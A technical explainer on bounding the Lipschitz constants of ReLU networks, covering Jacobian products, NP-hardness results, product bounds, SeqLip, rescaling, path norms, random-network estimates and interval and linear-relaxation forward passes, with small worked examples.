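# Estimating Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks layer by layer, and why backward estimates worsen toward the first layers

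## What is the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network, and why is it bounded rather than computed?

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If the constant is 5, moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most five times that distance. A neural network is also a function, from one list of numbers (such as the pixels of an image) to another (such as a score for each class), so the same definition applies. Small, well-chosen changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, and a small enough Lipschitz constant prevents this.

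These constants have two main uses here. A robustness certificate combines the constant with the margin (the predicted class's score minus a competing class's score) to give a distance within which no change to the input can alter the prediction. An error budget limits how much rounding or approximation error each layer may introduce, based on the error allowed in the output and the network's sensitivity to that layer.

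### The network and its constant

A feedforward ReLU network with $n$ layers applies $n$ affine maps (multiplication by a matrix, then a shift), with a simple nonlinear step between them. Write $h_0 = x$ for the input. For the hidden layers $i = 1, \dots, n-1$,

$$z_i = W_i h_{i-1} + b_i, \qquad h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i),$$

and the last layer is affine: $f(x) = W_n h_{n-1} + b_n$. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, replaces every negative entry of a vector with zero and leaves the rest alone. The entries of $z_i$ are the pre-activations of layer $i$. A neuron is on where its pre-activation is positive and off where it is negative. Since the count runs over weight matrices, a "two-layer" network has a single hidden layer.

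The Lipschitz constant of $f$ over a set $X$ of inputs is the smallest number $L$ such that $\|f(x) - f(y)\|_\beta \le L\,\|x - y\|_\alpha$ for all $x$ and $y$ in $X$. It is global if $X$ contains every possible input, and local if $X$ is a stated region, usually a small ball around one input. A local constant never exceeds the global one and is often much smaller.

The subscripts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stand for the norms that measure distance at the input and at the output, and the Lipschitz constant depends on both. For example, the function that adds up the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image has a constant of 784 if input distance is the largest change in any single pixel (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), because all the pixels can change by that amount at once. The constant is 28 in the Euclidean ($\ell_2$) norm, and 1 if distance is the sum of the absolute changes (the $\ell_1$ norm). A bound in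 one norm can be converted to another, but the conversion can loosen it by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ or even $d$ for $d$ inputs.

### The Jacobian as a product

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its neurons cut the input space into polyhedral pieces, and on each piece every neuron stays either on or off. There the ReLU of layer $i$ acts as multiplication by a switch matrix $D_i$, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The whole network is then an affine map on that piece, and its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, is

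$$J = W_n D_{n-1} W_{n-1} \cdots D_1 W_1.$$

The weights are fixed, so the Jacobian varies with the input only through the switches. It is convenient to build the product from the left, one layer at a time. Let $S_i$ be the sensitivity matrix of layer $i$, the Jacobian of the output with respect to $h_i$. Then

$$S_{n-1} = W_n, \qquad S_{i-1} = S_i D_i W_i,$$

and $S_0$ is the Jacobian with respect to the input. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, follows the same recurrence. Only $S_{n-1}$ is free of switches, and every step toward the input brings in those of one more layer.

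On the boundaries between pieces, some pre-activation is exactly zero and the ordinary derivative may not exist. The Clarke Jacobian, a generalised derivative, is still defined there, as the set of Jacobians of the adjoining pieces and all their weighted averages. Jordan and Dimakis proved in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) that, for any choice of norms, the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest norm of any matrix in the Clarke Jacobians across the region. The norm of a matrix here is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, with the input measured in the $\alpha$ norm and the output in the $\beta$ norm. An average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest among them, so it is enough to consider the Jacobians inside the pieces.

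The theorem requires the region to be convex, a condition its original statement omits. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, point out that the proof needs convexity because it follows the straight line between two inputs, which could otherwise leave the region. In a horseshoe-shaped region, for example, the function can increase gradually from one tip to the other while the tips lie close together. The difference in output between the tips, divided by the distance between them, can then exceed the norm of every Jacobian in the region. The regions normally used, balls and boxes, are convex.

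Software can still return the wrong derivative at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$ and so has slope 1 everywhere. PyTorch sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 0, so it returns a derivative of 2 at $x = 0$. The error arises because two neurons have a kink at the same point of a one-dimensional input. Jordan and Dimakis show that the chain rule gives exactly the Clarke Jacobian for networks in "general position", where kinks do not coincide in this way, and that the weights violating this condition have measure zero. Randomly drawn weights therefore satisfy it with certainty in practice, though two neurons with identical weights would violate it. The problem does not affect an upper bound that allows both slopes, 0 and 1, at every neuron whose slope is uncertain, because such a bound already covers every adjoining linear piece.

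### Both passes on a small network

Consider two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, with

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_2 = 0.$$

Let the region be the square where both inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, which is the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 1 around the origin. For a single output and the $\ell_\infty$ norm on the input, the norm of $S_0$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

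At the input $(1, 0.5)$ the forward pass gives pre-activations $1 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$ and $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. The first neuron is on, the second is off, and the output is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The backward pass starts from $S_1 = W_2 = (2, -1)$. The switches turn this into $(2, 0)$, and multiplication by $W_1$ gives $S_0 = (2, 2)$, with norm 4. Other inputs set the switches differently:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | $S_0$ | Norm | Share of the square |
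|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 5/8 |
| off | on | $(-1, 2)$ | 3 | 1/4 |
| on | off | $(2, 2)$ | 4 | 1/8 |
| on | on | $(1, 4)$ | 5 | none |

Both neurons are on at $(10, 1)$, for example, but they are never both on in the square. Neuron 1 is on only when $x_2 > 1 - x_1$, and $1 - x_1$ is at least 0 in the square, so $x_2$ must be positive. Neuron 2 is on only when $x_1 > 1 + 2x_2$, which would then require $x_1 > 1$, outside the square. The local constant is therefore 4, and the global constant is 5.

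Such a table is out of reach for a network of realistic size, so the usual methods run the same two passes on bounds instead of on single values. The forward pass of bounds computes a pre-activation range for each neuron, a lower and an upper limit valid for every input in the region. Here the ranges are $[-3, 1]$ and $[-4, 2]$. Both contain zero, so both neurons are undecided (the literature often says unstable), and each slope may be 0 or 1. Writing $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the slopes, the backward pass has to bound

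$$S_0 = (2d_1 - d_2,\; 2d_1 + 2d_2).$$

An interval bound treats each entry separately. The first entry lies in $[-1, 2]$ and the second in $[0, 4]$, so the norm is at most $2 + 4 = 6$. The over-estimation factor, the computed bound divided by the true constant, is $6/4 = 1.5$.

The bound of 6 is too high for two reasons. The first entry reaches 2 only if neuron 2 is off, while the second reaches 4 only if neuron 2 is on, and accounting for this alone would lower the bound to 5. Lowering it from 5 to 4 also requires knowing that the two neurons are never on together inside the square, which depends on the geometry of the inputs and can't be determined from the two separate ranges. A cruder method ignores whether neurons are on or off. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the rule behind this method, which is that the constant of a composition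 is at most the product of its parts' constants, and notes that the ReLU's constant is 1. The product bound is therefore the product of the weight matrices' norms, which here is 3 × 3 = 9.

### Upper bounds, samples and exact values

Papers can use "the Lipschitz constant" for three different quantities. One is an upper bound, which is never below the true constant. A certificate or error budget computed from an upper bound may be more conservative than necessary, but it holds. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) prefer upper bounds because they ensure that the output cannot vary more than stated.

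Sampling gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. It involves drawing inputs from the region, computing the Jacobian norm at each and keeping the largest. None of these norms can exceed the true constant, but the largest is too low whenever the samples miss the steepest piece. In the small network, that piece covers an eighth of the square, so ten random inputs all miss it with probability $(7/8)^{10}$, about 26%. The estimate is then at most 3, and a certificate based on it would be false. In a network with hundreds of input dimensions, the steepest piece can occupy a vanishingly small share of the region.

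Computing the exact constant requires an exhaustive search over the possible switch settings. Jordan and Dimakis did this with a mixed-integer solver and used the exact values to measure the error of other methods. In one test, they measured the constant over $\ell_\infty$ balls of radius 0.1 for networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Random sampling underestimated the true constant by 42% on average, while methods that guarantee an upper bound overestimated it by 39% to 213%. CLEVER, which extrapolates from sampled gradients using extreme-value statistics, was 37% too low on these networks and 28% too high on networks trained on synthetic data, so its estimates cannot be relied on as either upper or lower bounds.

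Sampling can do much better than this. In experiments by Nazarov and colleagues on small untrained networks, estimates from 50,000 samples stayed close to the exact values, while an upper bound from LipSDP, a method based on semidefinite programming, was well above them. But sampling gives no sign of when it has failed. On one larger network, where no exact value was available, the LipSDP bound was at least 356% higher than the sampled estimate. Nazarov and colleagues attribute the gap to looseness in the upper bound. That is plausible given their results on smaller networks, but the two figures alone show only that the true constant lies somewhere between them.

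### Why no fast exact method exists

The small network had four switch settings to check. A network with 60 hidden neurons has up to $2^{60}$, more than $10^{18}$, and complexity theory gives strong reason to think that no algorithm is fast on every network. Scaman and Virmaux proved that deciding whether the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a two-layer ReLU network is below a given threshold is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, meaning one whose running time is bounded by a power of the problem's size, would yield one for every problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists consider that impossible (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

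The Lipschitz constant is hard to compute even when the network is a plain sum of ReLUs, $f(x) = \sum_r \mathrm{ReLU}(a_r^\top x)$. The gradient at any input is the sum of the vectors $a_r$ whose neurons are on, and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector obtainable by summing a subset of the $a_r$. (If $v$ is that longest sum, it must contain exactly the vectors with $a_r^\top v > 0$, and the input $x = v$ switches on exactly those neurons.) Choosing the best subset is a combinatorial problem, and Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, proved that its decision version is NP-complete, even though $f$ is convex and its minimum is easy to find.

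Jordan and Dimakis showed that even approximating the Lipschitz constant is hard for three-layer networks in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. They start from a graph and construct a network with one input and one second-layer neuron per vertex. A neuron is on only if its own input is near $+1$ or above and the inputs of all neighbouring vertices are near $-1$ or below. Two neighbours can never both be on, so the neurons that are on always correspond to an independent set, a set of vertices with no edge between any two. With the chosen output weights, each of these neurons contributes at most 1 to the gradient norm, and exactly 1 at suitable inputs. The largest gradient norm therefore equals the size of the largest independent set. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor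 that grows almost linearly with the number of inputs.

In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) extend the hardness of exact computation in two-layer networks to every $\ell_p$ norm, and report that approximation within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard for three layers. Even deciding whether a three-layer network ever outputs a nonzero value is NP-hard, and an estimate of the Lipschitz constant within any factor would make this easy to decide, because it would show whether the constant is zero or positive. If the constant is positive, the network's output varies and so must be nonzero somewhere. If it is zero, the output is the same everywhere, and evaluating the network at one input shows whether that output is zero.

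Having few inputs makes the exact constant practical to compute only if the network is also shallow. Froese and colleagues describe the direct method, which cuts the input space along the first layer's kinks, cuts each piece again along the second layer's, and so on, then takes the largest gradient norm over all the pieces. With $d$ inputs and $n-1$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons each, the number of pieces is at most of the order $m^{(n-1)d}$. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, that is about $10^8$ with two inputs and $10^{40}$ with ten. They prove that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that, even for deep networks with a single input, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 unless P = NP.

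These are all worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier to handle. Jordan and Dimakis's exact solver took 69 seconds on average for the 60-neuron digit networks, although the spread was as large as the average, and they do not expect the method to scale to large image classifiers. The theorems do imply that, if P ≠ NP, any polynomial-time procedure that always returns a valid upper bound must be very loose on some networks. For any given factor, there are three-layer networks whose Lipschitz constant it overestimates by more than that factor.

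## How loose is the product of the layers' own constants?

The product bound is the cheapest guaranteed upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. It needs one number per weight matrix and no information about the inputs. If a matrix $B$ stretches a vector by at most $\|B\|$, and $A$ then stretches the result by at most $\|A\|$, the two together stretch it by at most the product, so $\|AB\| \le \|A\|\,\|B\|$. A switch matrix can delete entries of a vector but never enlarge them, so $\|D_i\| \le 1$ in every $\ell_p$ norm. Applying both facts to the Jacobian gives

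$$\|J\| = \|W_n D_{n-1} W_{n-1} \cdots D_1 W_1\| \;\le\; \|W_n\|\,\|W_{n-1}\| \cdots \|W_1\|.$$

Multiplying the weight norms of only the layers after layer $i$ gives a bound for that layer, $\|S_i\| \le \|W_n\| \cdots \|W_{i+1}\|$, so each step toward the input adds one more factor.

In the Euclidean norm, $\|W\|$ is the largest singular value of $W$. The power method finds it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $W^\top W$ until the vector settles in the direction $W$ stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux adapted this to convolutional layers, whose full matrices are too large to write down, by computing $W^\top W x$ with automatic differentiation. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so the method has to run close to convergence for the product to remain an upper bound.

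*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects reports that the product overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant by factors ranging from about 100 to more than $10^{20}$.

### When the product is exact

Let $v_k$ be the unit vector that $W_k$ stretches most, and $u_k$ the unit vector along which the result points, so that $W_k v_k = \|W_k\|\,u_k$. For the product to be exact in the Euclidean norm, some change in the input must be stretched by the full amount at every layer. It has to start along $v_1$, and $W_1$ then turns it to $u_1$. The ReLU must pass $u_1$ on without shortening it, which means that every neuron with a nonzero entry in $u_1$ is on. The next matrix stretches the vector fully only if it arrives along $v_2$, so $u_1$ and $v_2$ must be the same direction, up to sign. The same must hold at every later layer, and a single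 input must set all the switches accordingly. (If several directions tie for the largest stretch, any of them will do.)

Take two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases, with

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a two-layer ReLU network without biases computes $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$, with $W_1 = W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$. Both matrices have norm 10, so the product bound is 100. This bound is exact, because when both inputs are positive, both neurons are on and the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$. If the diagonal entries of $W_2$ are swapped, the bound is still 100, but the Jacobian for positive inputs becomes $\mathrm{diag}(10, 10)$ and the true constant is 10.

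Kuang and colleagues prove that the product bound is exact for a single layer consisting of an affine map with a generic square matrix followed by a ReLU, because some input turns on all the neurons at once. The bound can become loose only when a second weight matrix follows.

### Misaligned directions

A layer can also cancel changes from the layer before it. Let one input feed two neurons through $W_1 = (1, 1)^\top$, and let $W_2 = (1, -1)$. The output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0$, so the constant is 0, but both matrices have norm $\sqrt 2$ and the product is 2. The first layer's output changes only along $(1, 1)$, while the second layer responds most to changes in the perpendicular direction, $(1, -1)$.

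Kuang and colleagues extend this example to $d$ neurons with alternating output signs. If all the biases are equal, the neurons turn on together and the true constant is 0. If the neurons with negative output weights have bias 1 and the others have bias $-1$, only the negative half is on between $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, and the true constant is $d/2$. The product bound is $d$ in both cases, because the weights are the same and the bound doesn't depend on the biases.

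Cancellation can occur without any ReLUs. Suppose several invertible matrices multiply to the identity, whose constant is 1. Kuang and colleagues show that the bound, the product of the matrices' own constants, is 1 only if each matrix stretches all directions equally. Their argument also implies that the bound is at least the condition number of any one of the matrices (its largest stretch divided by its smallest). If one layer stretches one direction 100 times as much as another and a later layer undoes this, the bound is at least 100.

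To estimate how much misalignment loosens the bound in a deep network, Scaman and Virmaux consider an idealised case in which each matrix has one dominant direction and the dominant directions of neighbouring layers are random. For two such directions, written as unit vectors $u$ and $v$ with $m$ entries each, the sum of the products $u_j v_j$ is largest when the switches keep exactly the positions where the product is positive. In high dimension the entries behave like independent Gaussians divided by $\sqrt m$, so the absolute values $|u_j v_j|$ sum to about $2/\pi$, and the positive products contribute half of that, or $1/\pi$. Each hidden layer therefore passes on at most about a third of what the product bound allows, and with five weight matrices the bound is too high by a factor of about $\pi^4$, or nearly 100.

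The reduction shrinks quickly when the other singular values are not negligible. If the second singular value is a tenth of the first in every matrix, Scaman and Virmaux's theorem guarantees a reduction by a factor of only about 1.9 per hidden layer, instead of 3.1.

### SeqLip

Their method SeqLip takes the switches into account one hidden layer at a time. It starts by dropping the requirement that an actual input produce the switch settings, and allows any combination. Maximising the Jacobian norm over all combinations at once is still too hard, so SeqLip cuts the product into pieces that contain one switch matrix each. It writes each weight matrix as $W_i = U_i \Sigma_i V_i^\top$, the singular value decomposition, in which $U_i$ and $V_i$ only rotate or reflect and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma_i$ does the stretching. An inner matrix borders on two hidden layers, so each of its neighbours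 gets the square root of its stretching. The bound is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} \max_{D_i} \big\|\tilde\Sigma_{i+1} V_{i+1}^\top D_i\, U_i \tilde\Sigma_i\big\|_2,$$

where $\tilde\Sigma_i$ is $\Sigma_i^{1/2}$ for an inner matrix and $\Sigma_i$ for the first and the last. Each factor depends on the switches of one hidden layer only. For a layer of 20 neurons, a computer can try all $2^{20}$ settings, about a million. The result is a valid upper bound and never exceeds the product bound. In the example with $d$ neurons of alternating sign it is $d/2$, which is exact for one choice of biases and still infinitely too high for the other.

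Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer on a synthetic function of two variables. With only two inputs, the steepest slope found on a fine grid of points is close enough to the true Lipschitz constant to stand in for it, though it is technically a lower bound.

| Weight matrices | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Product ÷ grid | SeqLip ÷ grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
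| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 | 10 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 | 20 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 144 |

The measured constant grows less than threefold from the shallowest network to the deepest, while the product bound grows almost 600-fold. At ten layers, SeqLip lowers the bound by a factor of about 8, far less than the $\pi^9 \approx 30{,}000$ of the idealised case, and its estimate is still 144 times too high. Part of the remaining error comes from cutting the network into factors, because the direction that maximises one factor need not match the direction that maximises its neighbour. Another part comes from switch settings that no input produces.

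For wider layers, SeqLip is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. Trying every setting is impossible, so Scaman and Virmaux search for the maximum by gradient ascent, which may stop at a local one. If the search misses the true maximum, the factor is too small, and the product of such factors could fall below the true constant. For very large layers they also keep only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix, which discards some of the stretching. In their tests, the ascent came within 1% of the exact maximum whenever they could compute it, but they could do so only for small layers. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the approximate SeqLip value is $5.45 \times 10^6$, compared with a guaranteed product bound of $3.62 \times 10^7$.

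### Dead neurons

A dead neuron is off for every input. It passes nothing on, yet the product bound includes its weights in full. Kuang and colleagues give a case with two neurons in a row:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

Since $y$ is never negative, the value entering the second ReLU is never positive and $z$ is always 0. The true constant is 0 and the product bound is $10^6$.

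Deleting dead neurons would solve this, but someone first has to prove that they are dead. A second construction of theirs shows why that can be difficult. With a large weight $\alpha$ and two thresholds $a < b$, let

$$z = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(b - a - \mathrm{ReLU}(t - a)\big),$$

where $t$ is the output of an earlier neuron. If $t$ is below $a$, the inner ReLU is off and $z$ is constant. If $t$ is above $b$, the outer one is off and $z$ is 0. Only between $a$ and $b$ does $z$ respond to $t$, with slope $-\alpha$. With $\alpha$ equal to a million, the answer hinges on whether $t$ can enter that interval, which depends on all the layers before it. It also depends on the region of inputs. Far more neurons stay off throughout a small ball than over the whole input space, but the product bound has the same value for every region.

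### Rescaling

For any positive $\lambda$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda t) = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\lambda$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\lambda$ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, but it can change the product bound. In the earlier small network, $W_1$ has the rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$, and $W_2 = (2, -1)$. The largest sum of absolute values in a row is 3 for each matrix, so the product bound in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is 9. Rescaling the first neuron with $\lambda = 100$ changes its row in $W_1$ to $(100, 100)$ and changes $W_2$ to $(0.02, -1)$, which raises the bound to $200 \times 1.02 = 204$. The bound grows without limit as $\lambda$ increases, and Kuang and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has equivalent versions with arbitrarily large product bounds.

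Rescaling can also lower the bound. In the diagonal example, where the product is 100 and the true constant is 10, setting $\lambda$ to 1/10 for the first neuron makes the bound exact, because $W_1$ becomes the identity and $W_2$ stretches both directions by 10. No rescaling lowers the product for the pair $(1,1)^\top$ and $(1,-1)$.

Kuang and colleagues tested how much of the looseness in a trained network can be removed this way. They trained a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 10 outputs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until it classified at least 97% of the test images correctly. They then used a standard numerical optimiser to search for the 200 positive scale factors, one per hidden neuron, that minimise the product of the three Euclidean norms. For comparison, they ran ECLipsE, a method based on semidefinite programming that also bounds the global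 constant.

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 26.78 | – |
| Product bound after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling alone closes about 54% of the gap between the product bound and ECLipsE, in about a ninth of the time. How much of the total looseness it removes is unknown, because nobody computed the true constant, which may be well below 17.88. The test covers only one shallow network, whose product bound was just 1.5 times the ECLipsE value before rescaling. Kuang and colleagues say that the gap between ECLipsE and the rescaled product almost disappears in other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, but they give no figures.

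### Path norms

For the $\ell_\infty$ norm on the input, the best rescaling needs no search. A path runs from an input through one neuron in each hidden layer to an output, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. Each entry of the Jacobian corresponds to one input and one output, and is the sum of the weights of the paths between them on which every neuron is on. The sum of the absolute weights of all paths, on or off, is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, called the $\ell_1$ path norm. A single forward pass computes this sum without listing the enormous number of paths, if every weight is replaced by its absolute value, the biases and ReLUs are removed, and the input is a vector of ones. In the small network, the hidden layer then has values 2 and 3, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 3 = 7$.

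The path norm lies between the true global constant of 5 and the product bound of 9. Latorre, Rolland and colleagues (2020) proved this ordering in *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* for networks with one hidden layer and differentiable activations whose slopes lie between 0 and 1. They note that the path norm can equal the product only if the absolute values of the incoming weights have the same sum for every hidden neuron. The sums here are 2 and 3, so the two bounds differ.

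*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to ReLU networks of any depth, including those with skip connections and max-pooling, but not to attention layers. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one weight on a path by $\lambda$ and divides the next by $\lambda$, so the path norm stays the same. In ordinary layered networks, the path norm never exceeds the product of the layers' largest absolute row sums, and the two become equal after a suitable rescaling. This rescaling starts at the first layer and divides each hidden neuron's incoming weights by the sum of their absolute values, then multiplies its outgoing weights by that sum. Every hidden matrix then has norm 1, so the product equals the norm of the last matrix. In the small network, this turns $W_2$ into $(4, -3)$, with norm 7.

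The path norm removes only the looseness due to scale. It adds absolute values, so paths of opposite sign do not cancel, and it includes paths through neurons that are off. It is 2 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $10^6$ for the dead pair of neurons, no better than the product in either case.

A related bound measures changes to the weights instead of the input, which matters when the error comes from rounding the weights. List the weights of all the paths in a vector $\Phi(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and include paths that start from a bias. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, proved that

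$$\|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta'}(x)\|_1 \le \max(\|x\|_\infty, 1)\,\|\Phi(\theta) - \Phi(\theta')\|_1,$$

provided no parameter changes sign between $\theta$ and $\theta'$. They call the distance on the right the path-metric. Like the path norm, it does not depend on how the neurons are scaled, whereas the ordinary distance between two sets of weights does. If every parameter is rounded toward zero, the path-metric is simply the path norm before rounding minus the path norm after it, with bias paths included in both, and takes two forward passes.

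Suppose, for example, that we set the weight $-1$ from the second hidden neuron of the small network to 0. The paths through this neuron have absolute weights 1 and 2 from the inputs and 1 from the neuron's bias of $-1$, so the path-metric gives a bound of 4 on the change in output for inputs between $-1$ and $1$. The largest actual change is 2, at the corner $(1, -1)$. The bound is twice as large because the negative bias reduces the neuron's value there, while the path-metric adds the bias's absolute value.

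### Random networks

For networks with random weights, the size of the true constant can be estimated theoretically. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study networks with $d$ inputs, one output and $L$ hidden layers of $N$ neurons. The weights are independent Gaussians with standard deviation $\sqrt{2/N}$, or 1 in the last layer. This is close to a common initialisation and, without biases, keeps the average squared length of a signal constant from layer to layer.

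Without biases, and for sufficiently wide networks, they find that with high probability the global constant is of the order of

$$\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)} \ \text{ in the Euclidean norm}, \qquad d\,\sqrt{\ln(eL)} \ \text{ in the } \ell_\infty \text{ norm}.$$

The upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor, so their ratio doesn't grow with width or depth. Depth also has little effect on the bounds themselves, since going from one hidden layer to a hundred raises $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ only from 1 to about 2.4.

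The product bound grows much faster with depth on the same networks. A large square Gaussian matrix with this standard deviation has a Euclidean norm of about $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$. Ten hidden layers have nine such matrices between them, which alone contribute a factor of about 11,600, while $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$ is 1.8. The path norm grows even faster, because a row of 100 such weights has an absolute sum of about 11. Invariance to rescaling does not prevent this growth, which comes from ignoring the cancellation among thousands of paths with random signs.

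The theory is less complete for networks with biases. The lower bounds hold for any biases. Very far from the origin, the biases are negligible compared with the signal, so every slope of the network without biases also occurs, at least in the limit, in the network with them. For biases from a fixed symmetric distribution with a bounded density and light enough tails, the upper bound has $\sqrt L + \sqrt{\ln N}$ in place of $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$. The gap therefore grows roughly with the square root of the depth, and very slowly with the width. For ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, it is a factor of about 3, apart from unknown constants. An earlier upper bound by the same group, for the Euclidean norm, grew exponentially with depth only because the estimate was weak.

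The theorems don't show that trained deep networks also have small constants, or that nearly all of their product bound is slack, because the proofs use the independence of the layers. At a fixed input, for instance, Dirksen and colleagues can replace the switches by fair coin tosses independent of the weights. Training adjusts all the layers together to reduce a common error, so it can align the directions that neighbouring layers amplify strongly. It can also change the size of the weights.

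The networks in use are also much narrower than the theorems require. The result for networks without biases needs a width of at least order $d L^6 \ln(eL)$. With $d = 784$ inputs and $L = 2$ hidden layers, that is about 85,000 neurons per layer, up to an unknown constant, while the MNIST network of Kuang and colleagues has 100. Results for random weights are most likely to carry over to trained networks that are extremely wide and whose weights barely move during training. Dirksen and colleagues report that the results have been extended to such networks for smooth activation functions, and leave trained ReLU networks to future work.

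## How does a forward pass bound what each neuron can do?

A local estimate can improve on the product bound and the path norm by finding neurons that never switch inside the region. To find them, it needs each neuron's pre-activation range $[l, u]$ over the region. A neuron with $l \ge 0$ is always on there. A neuron with $u \le 0$ is always off, and its weights drop out of the Jacobian. Only neurons with $l < 0 < u$ might switch.

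The small network from before has pre-activations $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and $x_1 - 2x_2 - 1$ and output $2h_1 - h_2$. This time the region is a square with centre $(2, 0)$ and half-width $\varepsilon$. Both pre-activations are 1 at the centre. Inside the square, the first can change by up to $2\varepsilon$ and the second by up to $3\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/3, both neurons are on everywhere in the square, the Jacobian is $(1, 4)$, and the local constant is exactly 5 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Neuron 2 becomes undecided when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/3, and neuron 1 when it exceeds 1/2.

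The first layer's ranges are exact because its pre-activations are affine functions of the input. In deeper layers, computing exact ranges is intractable in general, so a forward pass computes limits that are guaranteed to contain the true range but may be too wide. If the wider range contains zero when the true range does not, the neuron counts as undecided even though it never switches.

### Interval propagation

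The cheapest forward pass keeps a centre $c$ and a radius $r$ for every neuron and ignores any connection between neurons. An affine layer turns them into

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Each incoming value can be off-centre by its radius, and in the worst case all these deviations push the result in the same direction, so their sizes add up. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it can act on the two limits $c' - r'$ and $c' + r'$ separately, and the new limits give the next centre and radius. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, writes the same rule with lower and upper limits instead of centres and radii.

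With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the square around $(2, 0)$ has input radii $(0.4, 0.4)$. The pre-activations have centres $(1, 1)$ and radii $(0.8, 1.2)$, so their ranges are $[0.2, 1.8]$ and $[-0.2, 2.2]$. The ReLU leaves the first range unchanged and cuts the second to $[0, 2.2]$, so the hidden layer has centres $(1, 1.1)$ and radii $(0.8, 1.1)$. The output $2h_1 - h_2$ has centre $2 \times 1 - 1.1 = 0.9$ and radius $2 \times 0.8 + 1.1 = 2.7$, which gives the range $[-1.8, 3.6]$.

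The true range is $[-1, 3]$. The upper limit of 3.6 would require $h_1 = 1.8$ and $h_2 = 0$ at the same input. But $h_1$ reaches 1.8 only at the corner $(2.4, 0.4)$, where $h_2$ is 0.6.

### Linear relaxations

To keep track of such connections, a method can express each neuron's limits as linear functions of the input. Only undecided neurons stand in the way, since a neuron that is always on or always off is already linear. Fast-Lin, the method of Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, encloses an undecided ReLU between two parallel lines:

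$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l) \qquad \text{for } l \le z \le u.$$

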